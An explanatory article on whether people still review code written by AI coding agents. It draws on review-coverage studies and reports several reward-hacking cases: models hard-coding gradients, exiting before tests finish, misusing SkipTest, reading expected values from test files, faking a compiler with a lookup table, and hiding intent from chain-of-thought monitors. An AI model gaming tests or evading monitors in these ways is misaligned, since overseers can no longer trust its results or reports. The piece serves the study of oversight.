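# Human code review when AI agents write most of the code

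## How did reading code expose reward hacking by AI models?

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program before it joins the project's shared code. For decades both the author and the reviewer were people, but since about 2025 many of the authors have been coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and tests, and propose finished changes with little human help. Some of these agents cheat, and in 2024 and 2025 researchers caught AI models faking results on programming tasks, largely because the models left behind code and written reasoning that a person could follow. Agents now produce changes faster than people read them, so it matters what reading contributed in those early cases and what else it needed to work.

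### What reviewers do

On GitHub, a widely used site for sharing code, a programmer who wants to change a project copies it, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal that the project take in the edits. The reviewer looks at a display of the lines that the change would add, remove or alter, and attaches comments to particular lines. The author replies or revises until the reviewer approves or somebody drops the proposal. To accept a pull request into the shared code is to merge it. (Programmers at Meta call the proposal a diff, and they "land" it.)

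This routine grew out of the code inspection, which Michael Fagan set out in 1976. A group met and went through a program line by line. Inspections found defects but took a lot of time, and most organisations later moved to lighter reviews that people do alone, in a software tool, when it suits them. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird examined what these lighter reviews achieved at Microsoft in 2012. They watched and interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first, but only 78 of the comments (14%) concerned a defect. Of those, 65 were about small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and five were about security.

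Bacchelli and Bird attributed the gap to the difficulty of understanding code changes. Reviewers struggled to work out why an author had made a change, and the programmers said that finding defects takes more understanding than any other use of review. Nine in ten said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same code. These results are relevant to fears that AI is making a dependable check unreliable, because review already missed a good deal when people wrote all the code.

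Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, interviewed one of Google's first employees, who explained that the company introduced review mainly to make developers write code that other people could understand. Catching bugs was welcome but secondary. Across nine million reviewed changes, the median change altered 24 lines, and a change usually needed only one reviewer. Developers spent about three hours a week reviewing. When the researchers asked 44 engineers about a recent review, two said that the comments had turned up a bug, though all 44 thought code review at Google was valuable. Reid, summarising the Google findings in *Modern code review*, writes that code authors looked to a project lead for teaching and maintaining shared norms, to teammates for protection against accidents, and to other teams for gatekeeping.

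Review also makes people answer for their work. Managers at Microsoft valued it partly because it kept anyone from changing the product in secret, and one told Bacchelli and Bird that having to explain code to peers "drives a higher standard of coding". Counting review comments misses that effect because it happens before the reviewer sees the code. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), which draws on interviews with software engineers, likens accountability among colleagues to a social contract in which each author answers to the team and the team shares responsibility for the code. When a language model reviews the code, the engineers answer only to their own professional standards.

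Someone who reviews the same colleague's code for years learns where that colleague is careless. That kind of knowledge is harder to build up about a coding agent because, as *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out, a language model's competence is uneven and varies from one attempt to the next. Reviewers also decide whether to accept the agent's changes without seeing the reasoning behind them.

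### Passing the test without doing the work

Programmers check code with unit tests, short programs that run one piece of the code and compare its output with the right answer. AI companies also use these tests to train models. In reinforcement learning, a method behind most current coding models, the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Companies can conveniently score code by whether it passes the tests, but passing is only a proxy for what they want, which is working code.

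Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure of success without doing what was wanted. People do it too. In 1902 the government in Hanoi paid citizens for each rat tail they handed in, and some began to farm rats. In programming, suppose someone asks for a function that recognises leap years, and the tests try only 1900 and 2000. A function that answers "yes" for 2000 and "no" for every other year will pass, but it is useless. Anyone who reads its three lines will see the problem at once, while someone who looks only at the test results will think it works.

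Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, did much the same in earnest. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an essay that collects early cases, describes how Anthropic asked the model to make a program for training other models run faster on particular hardware. The model made it seven times faster, but its further improvements failed tests of the program's gradients, the numbers that steer training. So the model wrote specific gradient values into the code, and the tests passed.

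Anthropic's user testing had not revealed the habit. It was rare in normal use and appeared mostly after several attempts at a task, according to a passage of the model's system card reproduced in *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. Although the fault was visible in the code, automated classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, found it in transcripts from the model's training before any user reported it.

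In the same month, the company Sakana AI presented its "AI CUDA Engineer", a system that rewrites kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips, to make them faster. Sakana's evaluation script ran the original kernel, then the new one, and compared their outputs. The original kernel left the right answer in the chip's memory. One of the new kernels ran very fast because it computed nothing and reused that memory, so its output was the answer already there.

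Sakana did not catch this before it released the system, but outsiders did by examining the published kernels. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, credits a Twitter user who looked at some of them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) records that other people tried to reproduce the speed-ups and failed, and that Sakana then admitted its system had found a way around the correctness check. If Sakana had released only its benchmark scores, outsiders would have had suspicions but no code to check.

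### Odd scores and close reading

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, describes a more elaborate hack by OpenAI's model o3, which had to write a fast kernel. The scoring program computed the correct answer, ran o3's kernel, compared the results and measured the time. o3's code searched the chain of running functions, including the scorer's, for the answer the scorer had just computed, and returned it. It also switched off the instruction that makes the timer wait for the graphics chip to finish. The scorer therefore recorded a correct result and a run time of almost zero. A comment in the code labelled the trick "shortcut path – nothing else to do".

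METR's staff could not read the records of every run. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with open-ended scores, they started with the runs that had scored implausibly well. When they found a hack, they read every run of the same task. This revealed far more attempts at hacking, because many had failed and so had not produced a suspicious score. On HCAST, a larger set of software tasks, scores have a ceiling, so cheating does not stand out. For those tasks, METR had another language model read the records and flag suspected hacks, which people then checked.

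Both filters, the AI monitor and the search for high scores, raised many false alarms and missed some hacks. When METR tried them on one set of runs by an older model, both filters caught the same two hacks, the monitor alone caught two more, and the search alone caught a fifth. METR counted hacking by o3 in 0.7% of HCAST runs and in every run on one of the RE-Bench tasks, but warned that its totals might be serious underestimates.

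METR asked the model ten times whether the plan for the kernel task matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time, so it had not misunderstood its instructions.

### OpenAI's study of a model in training

METR looked at finished models, while *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, which was still in training. It was a reasoning model, meaning that it writes a chain of thought, or working notes in more or less ordinary language, before and between its actions. Its tasks were to add features to existing code so that all the unit tests passed.

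During training, the model found two tricks that worked on almost every task. The first was to end the program before its tests had finished. A program that ends normally returns the number zero, and the command exit(0) forces such an ending. Because the tests run the model's code, a forced exit there stops the tests too, and a bug in OpenAI's set-up counted the early exit as success. In one instance, the model wrote in its notes that the real task was hard, then added, "This is unnatural but tests might pass". The tests passed, and the model received a high reward. The second trick misused SkipTest, a signal that Python programmers use to mark a test that does not apply, for instance on the wrong kind of computer. The model sent this signal from ordinary code outside the testing framework, which skipped tests it would otherwise have had to pass. Training reinforced both tricks until they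 affected nearly every task.

Baker and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, monitor the run with a simple instruction to look for signs of hacking. The researchers noticed the exit trick at the same time as the monitor. The monitor flagged the skipping trick before they saw it, but they thought they would probably have noticed it soon after, since such a common trick shows up even in a small sample.

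The monitor was more useful for finding the rarer hacks, which exploited a weakness in one task. In one case the model's code opened the test file while running, found the value that the test expected, and returned it. In another the model wrote a fake version of pandas, a standard library for handling data, and then deleted or hollowed out 19 other files until the tests passed. The model also found a compiled copy of the official solution that somebody had forgotten to remove, translated it back into readable code and copied it. The monitor flagged all of these hacks after OpenAI's existing safeguards had missed them. People then inspected what it flagged, worked out what had happened and repaired the faulty tasks. So even in the study that did most to make reward hacking visible, people often started reading only after an AI system had shown them where to look.

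The study also tested the monitor with and without access to the model's chain of thought. When the monitor could read it together with the model's commands, edits and final output, its recall, meaning the share of real hacks that it flagged, was 93% for the exit trick and 97% for the skipping trick. Without the chain of thought, recall fell to 40% and 80%. The monitor then missed most instances of the exit trick even though it could still see the model's edits, and the trick is so simple that the researchers could later pick out instances with a plain text search. These percentages cover only two known hacks. Baker and colleagues accepted that there could be many others that the monitor had missed and nobody had yet discovered.

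The researchers then tested whether they could use the monitor to train the hacking away. They gave a less advanced model the ability to edit the tests but told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests as the model left them but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes. When the reward didn't include the monitor, the model learned to cheat and wrote openly about doing so, and a monitor that read only its chain of thought caught nearly every case. They then changed the reward so that the model had to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. The model cheated less and produced more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical example, the model considers a few sensible approaches in its chain of thought, then rewrites a test so that it cannot fail. OpenAI's *Detecting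 misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the company's summary of the work, concludes that punishing bad thoughts leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and teaches models to hide their intent.

In that last experiment, the rewritten test was visible in the code, but the monitor missed it because the researchers had given the monitor only the notes.

### Code that can be read and code that someone reads

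An output is legible if a competent person who reads it can tell what it does. Every hack described above was legible in this sense, though some took a minute to understand and others took an afternoon. Exposing them also required somebody to look at the code, recognise the fault, and be in a position to do something about it.

Looking at the code is the easiest of these to take for granted. Sakana could have inspected its own kernels, but it announced them as a success. Anthropic's testers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet without coming across the test passes it had faked. In most of these cases, an implausibly good score, a speed-up that nobody could reproduce, or a flag from another model led the reader to the right code. A flag from another model may not be an independent check, since that model may share the blind spots of the one it monitors.

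METR found some hacks easy to spot because the model described its own strategy, but others took familiarity with the task and careful reading to tell a brittle trick from a clever optimisation. Bacchelli and Bird had found the same difficulty among Microsoft's reviewers, though the code there came from colleagues who could explain it and were not usually gaming the tests. In June 2025, METR could still write that when hacked code didn't work, a glance at it or a brief trial of the program would generally reveal the failure. Hacks have since become longer and more deliberate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes exploits that take more steps than before, and an episode in July 2026 in which OpenAI models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. A hack may also be buried in a program of many thousands of lines, where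 a glance will not find it.

The people who read the code also differed in how much they could do about what they found. OpenAI's researchers controlled the training run, so when they noticed a trick, they could fix the bug that allowed it, and the rate of hacking dropped steeply each time. The Twitter user who read Sakana's kernels could only publish the finding and leave the correction to the company. A reviewer with an open pull request has limited power, but can refuse the merge before the code enters the codebase.

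People can choose not to read code even when it is legible. In February 2025, the month of the Claude and Sakana cases, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named this practice "vibe coding" in a post that Fowler (2026) quotes in full in *Vibe Coding*. His method was to tell the model what to build, accept every change, paste any error message back in, and "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy no longer read the changes, and judged the method not too bad for throwaway weekend projects. A month later, in a reply that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, he admitted that he rarely went that far in practice and more often still looked at the code.

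Fowler reserves "vibe coding" for building software without looking at the code. He uses "agentic programming" when programmers let a model write everything but still review the result and care about its structure. In his view, vibe coding suits disposable software for its author or a few people who understand the risks. Many people now use "vibe coding" for both practices, so a programmer who says they vibe coded something may have read all of the code or none of it.

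## How much agent-written code do people still read, and how closely?

Software companies now publish how much of their code AI writes, but it is harder to count how much of that code people read, because reading leaves little trace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% by 2026, and Google says its developers review this code afterwards. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* describes internal Meta documents that set a goal of having agents assist with 55% of the code changes in some groups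 by the end of 2025.

Reviewers have more to read because the total amount of code has grown, along with the share written by AI. If the total had stayed the same, they would have no more to read than before, even with agents writing 80% of it.

### How much there is to read

The best figures on this growth come from Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year, significant lines in each diff that a person landed rose by 105.9%, and diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. It attributes more than 80% of the increase in diffs to agents. Multiplying the two growth factors (2.06 × 1.51) gives about 3.1 times as many lines per developer as a year earlier, which is a rough estimate because the two averages may not cover exactly the same changes.

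In the study by Sadowski and colleagues, developers at Google spent about three hours a week reviewing code. If their output had grown as much as Meta's, and they had read each line as closely as before, they would have needed more than nine hours a week, which is over a full working day. Reviewers who read faster miss more defects, so a common guideline, which goes back to a 2006 study of code review at Cisco, is to read no more than about 300 to 500 lines an hour.

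The growth at Anthropic is steeper. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which by the same calculation turns three hours of reviewing into 24. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the increase in useful work. This matters less for reviewers, who have to read wordy or unnecessary lines as well as useful ones.

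Meta's reviewers seem to be falling behind. Adams and colleagues report that the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours is dropping, though they don't give the numbers, and that some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting. This doesn't show that reviewers have become less thorough, since a late review may still be a careful one. But they conclude that having people read most diffs does not scale, and Meta now lets software approve some of the less risky ones. One of the company's coding agents, which handles routine jobs such as removing unused code, was landing about 3,000 diffs a week at the time of the study, and 59% of its changes landed without any human revisions. This could mean that reviewers found nothing to correct in those changes or that they did not look hard enough.

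The same growth is visible across GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts GitHub's 2025 total at roughly one billion commits (saved sets of edits). By mid-2026 GitHub was handling 275 million a week, a rate of 14 billion a year.

Some individual changes are too long for ordinary review. In late 2025 the maintainers of OCaml, a programming language, declined an AI-written pull request of about 13,000 lines to add debugging support. The median change in the Google study altered 24 lines, so this pull request was about 540 times as long. Reading it carefully once, at 400 lines an hour, would have taken more than 32 hours, and open-source maintainers have little time to spare for review.

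The OCaml maintainers could refuse the code because they had not asked for it. A company that uses its own agents has more reason to accept what they produce. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's services a thousand times rarer. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. If that engineer had spent 15 minutes reading each fix, the review would have taken 200 hours, or five working weeks, which is far less than four years but longer than the month in which the fixes shipped.

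Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that parts of the company's AI research and development are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute something. This figure measures involvement, which doesn't require reading the code. A developer can steer an agent by telling it to try a different approach, perhaps without opening a file. A colleague may also have carefully reviewed some of the other 12%.

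Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and to spend their time reviewing instead. It warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. According to The Next Web, review has already become the bottleneck inside the company.

### Whether anyone looks

Outsiders can't inspect the review records of Anthropic, Google or Meta, so researchers have mostly studied public projects on GitHub. Many of their studies use AIDev, a collection of pull requests by coding agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in AIDev from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. They found no recorded review on 61% of them. Another 23% had been reviewed only by AI systems,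 and the remaining 16% had some visible human participation.

Duma and colleagues checked whether agent-written code gets less review than human-written code by comparing the two in repositories (where each project's code is stored) for which they had pull requests of both kinds. In those repositories, reviewers of some sort had looked at 71% of the agents' changes and 65% of the people's.

| Pull requests | No recorded review | Reviewed only by AI | Some visible human participation |
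|---|---|---|---|
| All agent-written (33,596) | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Agent-written, shared repositories (9,616) | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Human-written, shared repositories (5,574) | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

The agents' small advantage in the shared repositories comes entirely from AI reviewers. People visibly took part in about 30% of cases, whether an agent or a person wrote the change.

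Most of the unreviewed changes are in repositories where the sample has only agent-written pull requests. Subtracting the second row from the first shows that about 74% of the pull requests in those repositories had no recorded review, and people visibly took part in about 10%. Whether a change gets reviewed therefore seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent wrote it. Duma and colleagues did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes, and the two groups of projects may differ in other ways. Still, the 61% figure is only weak evidence that reviewers neglect agents' work in particular, because projects that review code at all seem to review agent-written and human-written changes about equally often.

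"No recorded review" can also include pull requests that someone did review. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if nobody had commented on it, because they couldn't tell a silent approval from no review at all. A pull request would be in the first column of the table if a maintainer read every line and approved it without commenting, but in the last if someone glanced at the title and typed "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

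Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a more encouraging trend in a different collection of GitHub projects. Most of the paper builds a theory from what programmers have written about code review, but this finding comes from an opening analysis of each project's full pull-request history. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written changes had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes, where the share had stayed steady throughout. Agarwal and colleagues think developers were at first willing to merge agents' output unchecked and later came to review it much as they review each other's.

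If about 14% of merged human-written changes go without human review, people review about 86%. Duma and colleagues saw human participation in only 31% of the human-written changes they studied. This difference between the studies is far larger than the difference either one finds between agents and people in its closest comparison. Much of it probably comes from silent approvals and from the fact that only one study was limited to merged changes. A percentage of "reviewed" code therefore means little without knowing how the researchers counted reviews.

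### Who counts as a reviewer

The most important of these rules determines whether the developer who gave the agent its task can count as the reviewer. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, then reads, approves and merges the agent's pull request. Because the agent is the author, the programmer can count as a separate reviewer, and the change has passed human review. If the same programmer wrote the fix by hand, reread it and merged it, nobody would call that a review, though in both cases only one person has seen the code.

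Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. They report that whether the rate of independent review is higher or lower for agents' changes than for people's depends on how these developers are counted.

Whether agent-written changes appear to be reviewed more or less often than handwritten ones can depend on how the developer who invoked the agent is counted. In a hypothetical team that merges 100 agent-written changes, the invoking developer is the only reader of 40, a colleague reads 45, and nobody reads the other 15. The team also merges 100 handwritten changes, and colleagues read 65 of them. If the invoking developer counts as a reviewer, the team has reviewed 85% of the agent-written changes, compared with 65% of the handwritten ones.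 If that developer counts as the author, the figure for agent-written changes drops to 45%.

Both ways of counting are defensible. The invoking developer did not write the code and can compare it with what they asked for, so they may be better placed than a colleague to notice that the agent solved the wrong problem. But they also want the task finished, and if they described the problem badly, they may not notice that the code repeats their mistake. Code review traditionally involved an author who understood the code from writing it and a reviewer who came to it fresh. When an agent writes the code and only the invoking developer reads it, that developer has to fill both roles in a single reading.

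Newer data has the same problem. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) collected pull requests opened between December 2024 and September 2026. Farrag notes that many agent-written ones appear under the account of a developer who often works on the project. The study left out comments by the account that opened the pull request, which excludes a developer's comments on an agent's work when the agent used that developer's account but keeps them when the agent had its own account.

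*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories they examined. Of those policies, 74% required a human to be involved. Fewer than one in ten of the repositories therefore had such a requirement, and a policy can require involvement without anybody checking how closely the person read the code.

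Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they decide what deserves their attention. Respondents were more willing to review a change if it was limited in scope, if somebody had explained why the project needed it and tested it beyond the automatic checks, and if an identifiable person would answer questions and maintain the code. When these were missing, they described postponing the review, passing it to someone else or rejecting the change. They did not reject pull requests just because AI had written them. These are self-reports, partly about imagined scenarios, but they suggest that reviewers may decide how much of a change to read before they start reading it.

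A high rejection rate is poor evidence of careful review, because a pull request can also be rejected without anyone reading it closely. Farrag cites one study in which most of the rejected agent-written pull requests had no comments on specific lines of code, and another in which common reasons for rejection included duplicated work, failed tests and reviewers abandoning the pull request.

### How closely reviewers look

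Researchers cannot directly observe how closely reviewers read code, so they use measures such as comments and merge times. In a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues that Farrag summarises, the median pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether an agent or a person had written it, and people intervened in a smaller share of agents' changes than of people's. Agarwal and colleagues found that developers merged agents' changes several times faster than people's and discussed them less, even after allowing for the number of lines changed.

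Duma's data shows a similar difference within the shared repositories, where people took part in agent-written and human-written pull requests at almost the same rate but said less about the agents' code. Commands to an AI tool, such as an instruction to fix a failing check, made up 26% of people's comments on agent-written pull requests and 2% on human-written ones. Excluding these commands and messages to other automated systems, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones. Duma and colleagues caution that the remaining comments include remarks like "thanks" as well as detailed criticism, so even these counts somewhat overstate the amount of review.

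Some of the decline in discussion may come from reviewers who still read the code closely. A reviewer who finds a fault may just tell an agent to fix it, but would explain the fault to a human author and perhaps argue about it. Even so, less of the reasoning would be recorded where later readers can find it.

Other evidence, however, suggests that people do not simply approve agents' changes without scrutiny. Zhong and colleagues, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. That could mean that the reviewers were more demanding or that the code needed more repair. Haider and Zimmermann used a language model to sort 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests by theme, and the most frequent theme was whether the code worked correctly. At Microsoft in 2012, only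 14% of the comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted concerned a defect, though the two studies used different categories.

### Do reviewers get used to agents?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same reviewers over time, whereas the comparisons above are between groups of changes. The researchers chose 400 people from the AIDev collection who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests between January and July 2025, which gave them 11,429 reviews. They divided each person's reviews, in chronological order, into ten equal parts.

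On GitHub, a reviewer can approve a change, request changes or only comment. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews, the reviewers studied went from approving 27.9% of the time to 42.4%, and from requesting changes 11.2% of the time to 5.6%. Their average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The pull requests had not become shorter, so having less to read does not explain the trend.

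Yu and colleagues compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half and found that only 52% of reviewers had become more approving, while 28% had become less approving and 20% had not changed. Across all the reviews, approval rose by 6.7 percentage points between the two halves, less than half the rise between the first and last tenths. The rise was clearly distinguishable from chance only for reviewers of Copilot's changes.

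Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that agents' changes are usually sound and trusted them accordingly. They may have had so much work waiting that they let more of it through. Or they may have habituated, meaning that they stopped checking carefully after many uneventful approvals. Habituation is a serious possibility because psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who watch for rare events for a long time start to miss them.

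Yu and colleagues favour habituation over justified trust as the explanation for rising approval rates, mainly because of how many comments reviewers wrote. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points also wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose rate stayed much the same wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as ever.

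Comments mainly record a reviewer's objections, but this argument uses them to measure how closely the reviewer inspected the code. If the agents' code had fewer faults, a reviewer who read every line would also approve more of it and write fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality, and either less careful review or better code would produce the pattern they found.

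Yu and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the agents had simply improved. All four of the main agents in the study were updated during 2025, so if better code were the cause, approval should have tracked the date. In a statistical model fitted to each reviewer, approval was correlated with the number of reviews the person had done and hardly at all with the date. This is only weak evidence against a general improvement in the agents, because a person's later reviews always come at later dates, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Experience can also improve the code itself, since a developer who has used an agent for months may have learned which tasks to give it and how to describe them.

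The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that the changes spent longer in a queue and received less active reading. The longer queue is plausible, especially given what Meta reports about its own reviewers. But the data doesn't record how long anyone had the code open, so the longer wait doesn't settle how closely people read it either.

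In September 2026 two members of the team and a new co-author published a follow-up on the same reviewers, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026). It confirmed that approvals had risen but described the effect as small, with the average reviewer's approval rate rising from 30.5% to 36.6%. It also tested 10,104 comments for signs of carelessness, such as being more repetitive, less specific about the code or less likely to propose a remedy. None of its four measures showed a decline. Comments stayed about the same length, averaging 17.6 words in the earliest tenth and 17.5 in the latest. Together the two papers indicate that reviewers commented less often but in about as much detail as before, which is a milder finding than the first paper's title suggests.

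Yu, Liu and Zhang did find one change in the comments. They used a language model to represent each comment's meaning as a list of numbers, and a reviewer's later comments differed from the earlier ones by more than chance would produce. But the comments changed in different directions for different reviewers. People's comments may change because their project has moved on to other work, so this is weak evidence about how carefully they reviewed the code.

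The first paper reported that approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose. In the follow-up, Yu, Liu and Zhang see no clear trend in approval of human-written changes. Reviewers still do not seem to have become more lenient towards everybody, but the contrast between human-written and agent-written changes is weaker than it first appeared.

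The two papers are good evidence that people who kept reviewing agents' code in early 2025 approved somewhat more of it and objected somewhat less, but much weaker evidence that they read it less carefully. Yu, Liu and Zhang point out that the cleanest test would be to count the defects found after merging. If reviewers were right to trust the agents more, changes approved late in the period should have caused no more defects than those approved early on.

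### More coverage with less depth

The improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found need not conflict with Yu's finding, although they treat the two as a disagreement about whether human oversight is becoming stronger or weaker. Agarwal's trend concerns whether anybody reviewed a change, and Yu's concerns what happened when somebody did. If a project starts to require a person's approval before any merge, the share of changes without human review will fall to almost nothing. But its reviewers will have more changes to get through, and unless they also get more time, they will have less time for each change and read it less closely.

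It is unclear whether this has happened on GitHub, partly because the two studies hardly overlap in time. Yu's data ends in July 2025, while Agarwal and colleagues report a fall in unreviewed changes from mid-2025 into early 2026. Neither study shows how thorough human reviews were in the months when more agent-written changes began to get them.

Much of the GitHub evidence on both coverage and depth dates from 2025, and agents have changed a lot since. Anthropic reports that in early 2025 its models could manage software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and that a year later they could manage 12-hour tasks. Reviewers in Yu's study were mostly judging the work of earlier agents. Longer tasks tend to produce longer changes, and the longer a change is, the less an approval shows about how much of it the reviewer read. The projects were also public, with at least 100 stars,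 and people may review code differently there than at a company with deadlines and paid reviewers.

Farrag's collection, which runs to September 2026, provides some more recent evidence of people reading closely. Farrag used a program to search its 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests for those that named something in the project outside the change itself, which a reviewer can only do by knowing the surrounding code. At least 6.5% of the comments seem to do this, and probably more, since the program missed many. In one of them, an agent had edited the documentation for a tool that evaluates tables of data. The reviewer pointed out that people more commonly use a different version of the documented function, which was defined in a file the agent had not touched.

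## What does reward hacking look like in a change of thousands of lines?

Knowledge of the surrounding code matters more as changes get longer. The cheating that readers caught in 2024 and 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hard-coded gradients, was usually in a few identifiable lines. A program of many thousands of lines can pass its tests and still not work, even if every line looks reasonable.

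### Tests that combine features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) sets coding agents 30 tasks. The smallest is to write a JSON parser, which reads a common data format. The reference version that comes with the task is about 1,500 lines long. The largest is to write an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, and its reference version is about 110,000 lines long.

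For each task, the agent gets a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and visible tests that each check one feature. It writes code, runs the tests and revises until it runs out of attempts. Zhao and colleagues then run held-out tests, which the agent never sees and which combine the features as a real user would. These tests add no new requirements, since it is clear from the specification that people will use the features together. The reference version passes both sets of tests, and so would a program that met the specification. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

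One task is to build a database that answers queries written in SQL. In SQL, the JOIN command combines two tables, GROUP BY sorts rows into groups, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet a condition. Suppose one table lists employees with their salaries and department numbers, and another gives each department's name. To name the departments with an average salary above £50,000, the database has to join the tables, group the result by department name and discard the groups that average £50,000 or less. An agent might write separate code for each command. Its JOIN code attaches the right department name to each employee, and its GROUP BY code can group employees by department number. But the GROUP BY code reads only the original employees table, which has no column of department names, so the combined query fails.

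The gap measures how much better a program does on the visible tests than in combined use. If this task had 20 visible tests and 20 held-out ones (it really has 15 and 11), and the agent's database passed all 20 visible tests and 7 of the held-out ones, the gap would be 100% − 35% = 65 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues report the same two percentages for one database that an agent built. A half-finished database that passed 10 tests of each kind would have a gap of zero, so a bad program can have a small gap.

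### Larger tasks, larger gaps

Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 trials with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and an open-source agent called OpenCode, using models from late 2025 and early 2026. Strong and weak models alike ended up passing nearly all of the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. A developer who saw only the visible scores could hardly have told the models apart.

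The worst gaps grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (the paper's abstract gives 28). The reference kernel is about 73 times as long as the reference JSON parser, so on this trend its 90th-percentile gap would be some 50 points wider. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

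Size is a poor predictor of the gap on any particular task, though, because it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Size here means the number of lines in the reference version, not in the agent's own code. An agent can fake a big job with a fairly short program, so the trend is evidence that cheating gets worse on bigger jobs, but not necessarily in longer pull requests.

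Zhao and colleagues suggest that large programs are vulnerable because the connections between features multiply faster than the features do. Going from four features to 40 raises the number of pairs from six to 780, but a test suite that checks each feature once grows only from four tests to 40.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, at least when the researchers ranked them by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. But no model's average gap was zero, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points.

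Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably help either. The researchers tried three search strategies, or procedures for choosing which version of a program the agent should work on next. The typical gap stayed above zero under all three, and the worst gaps often widened as the search went on. A search that keeps whichever version scores best on the visible tests will do so whether that version is a good program or a hack.

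Letting the agent see harder tests did not consistently narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the SQL task fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points, so the improvement amounts to roughly three more passes. Richer visible tests widened the gap by 25 points on a task to build a C compiler and made little difference on several other tasks.

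### A fake compiler and a disconnected database

The compiler task also produced the most brazen hack. A C compiler translates C programs into instructions that a processor can run. Codex ran the test programs it could see through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" identified which test program it had received and looked up the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

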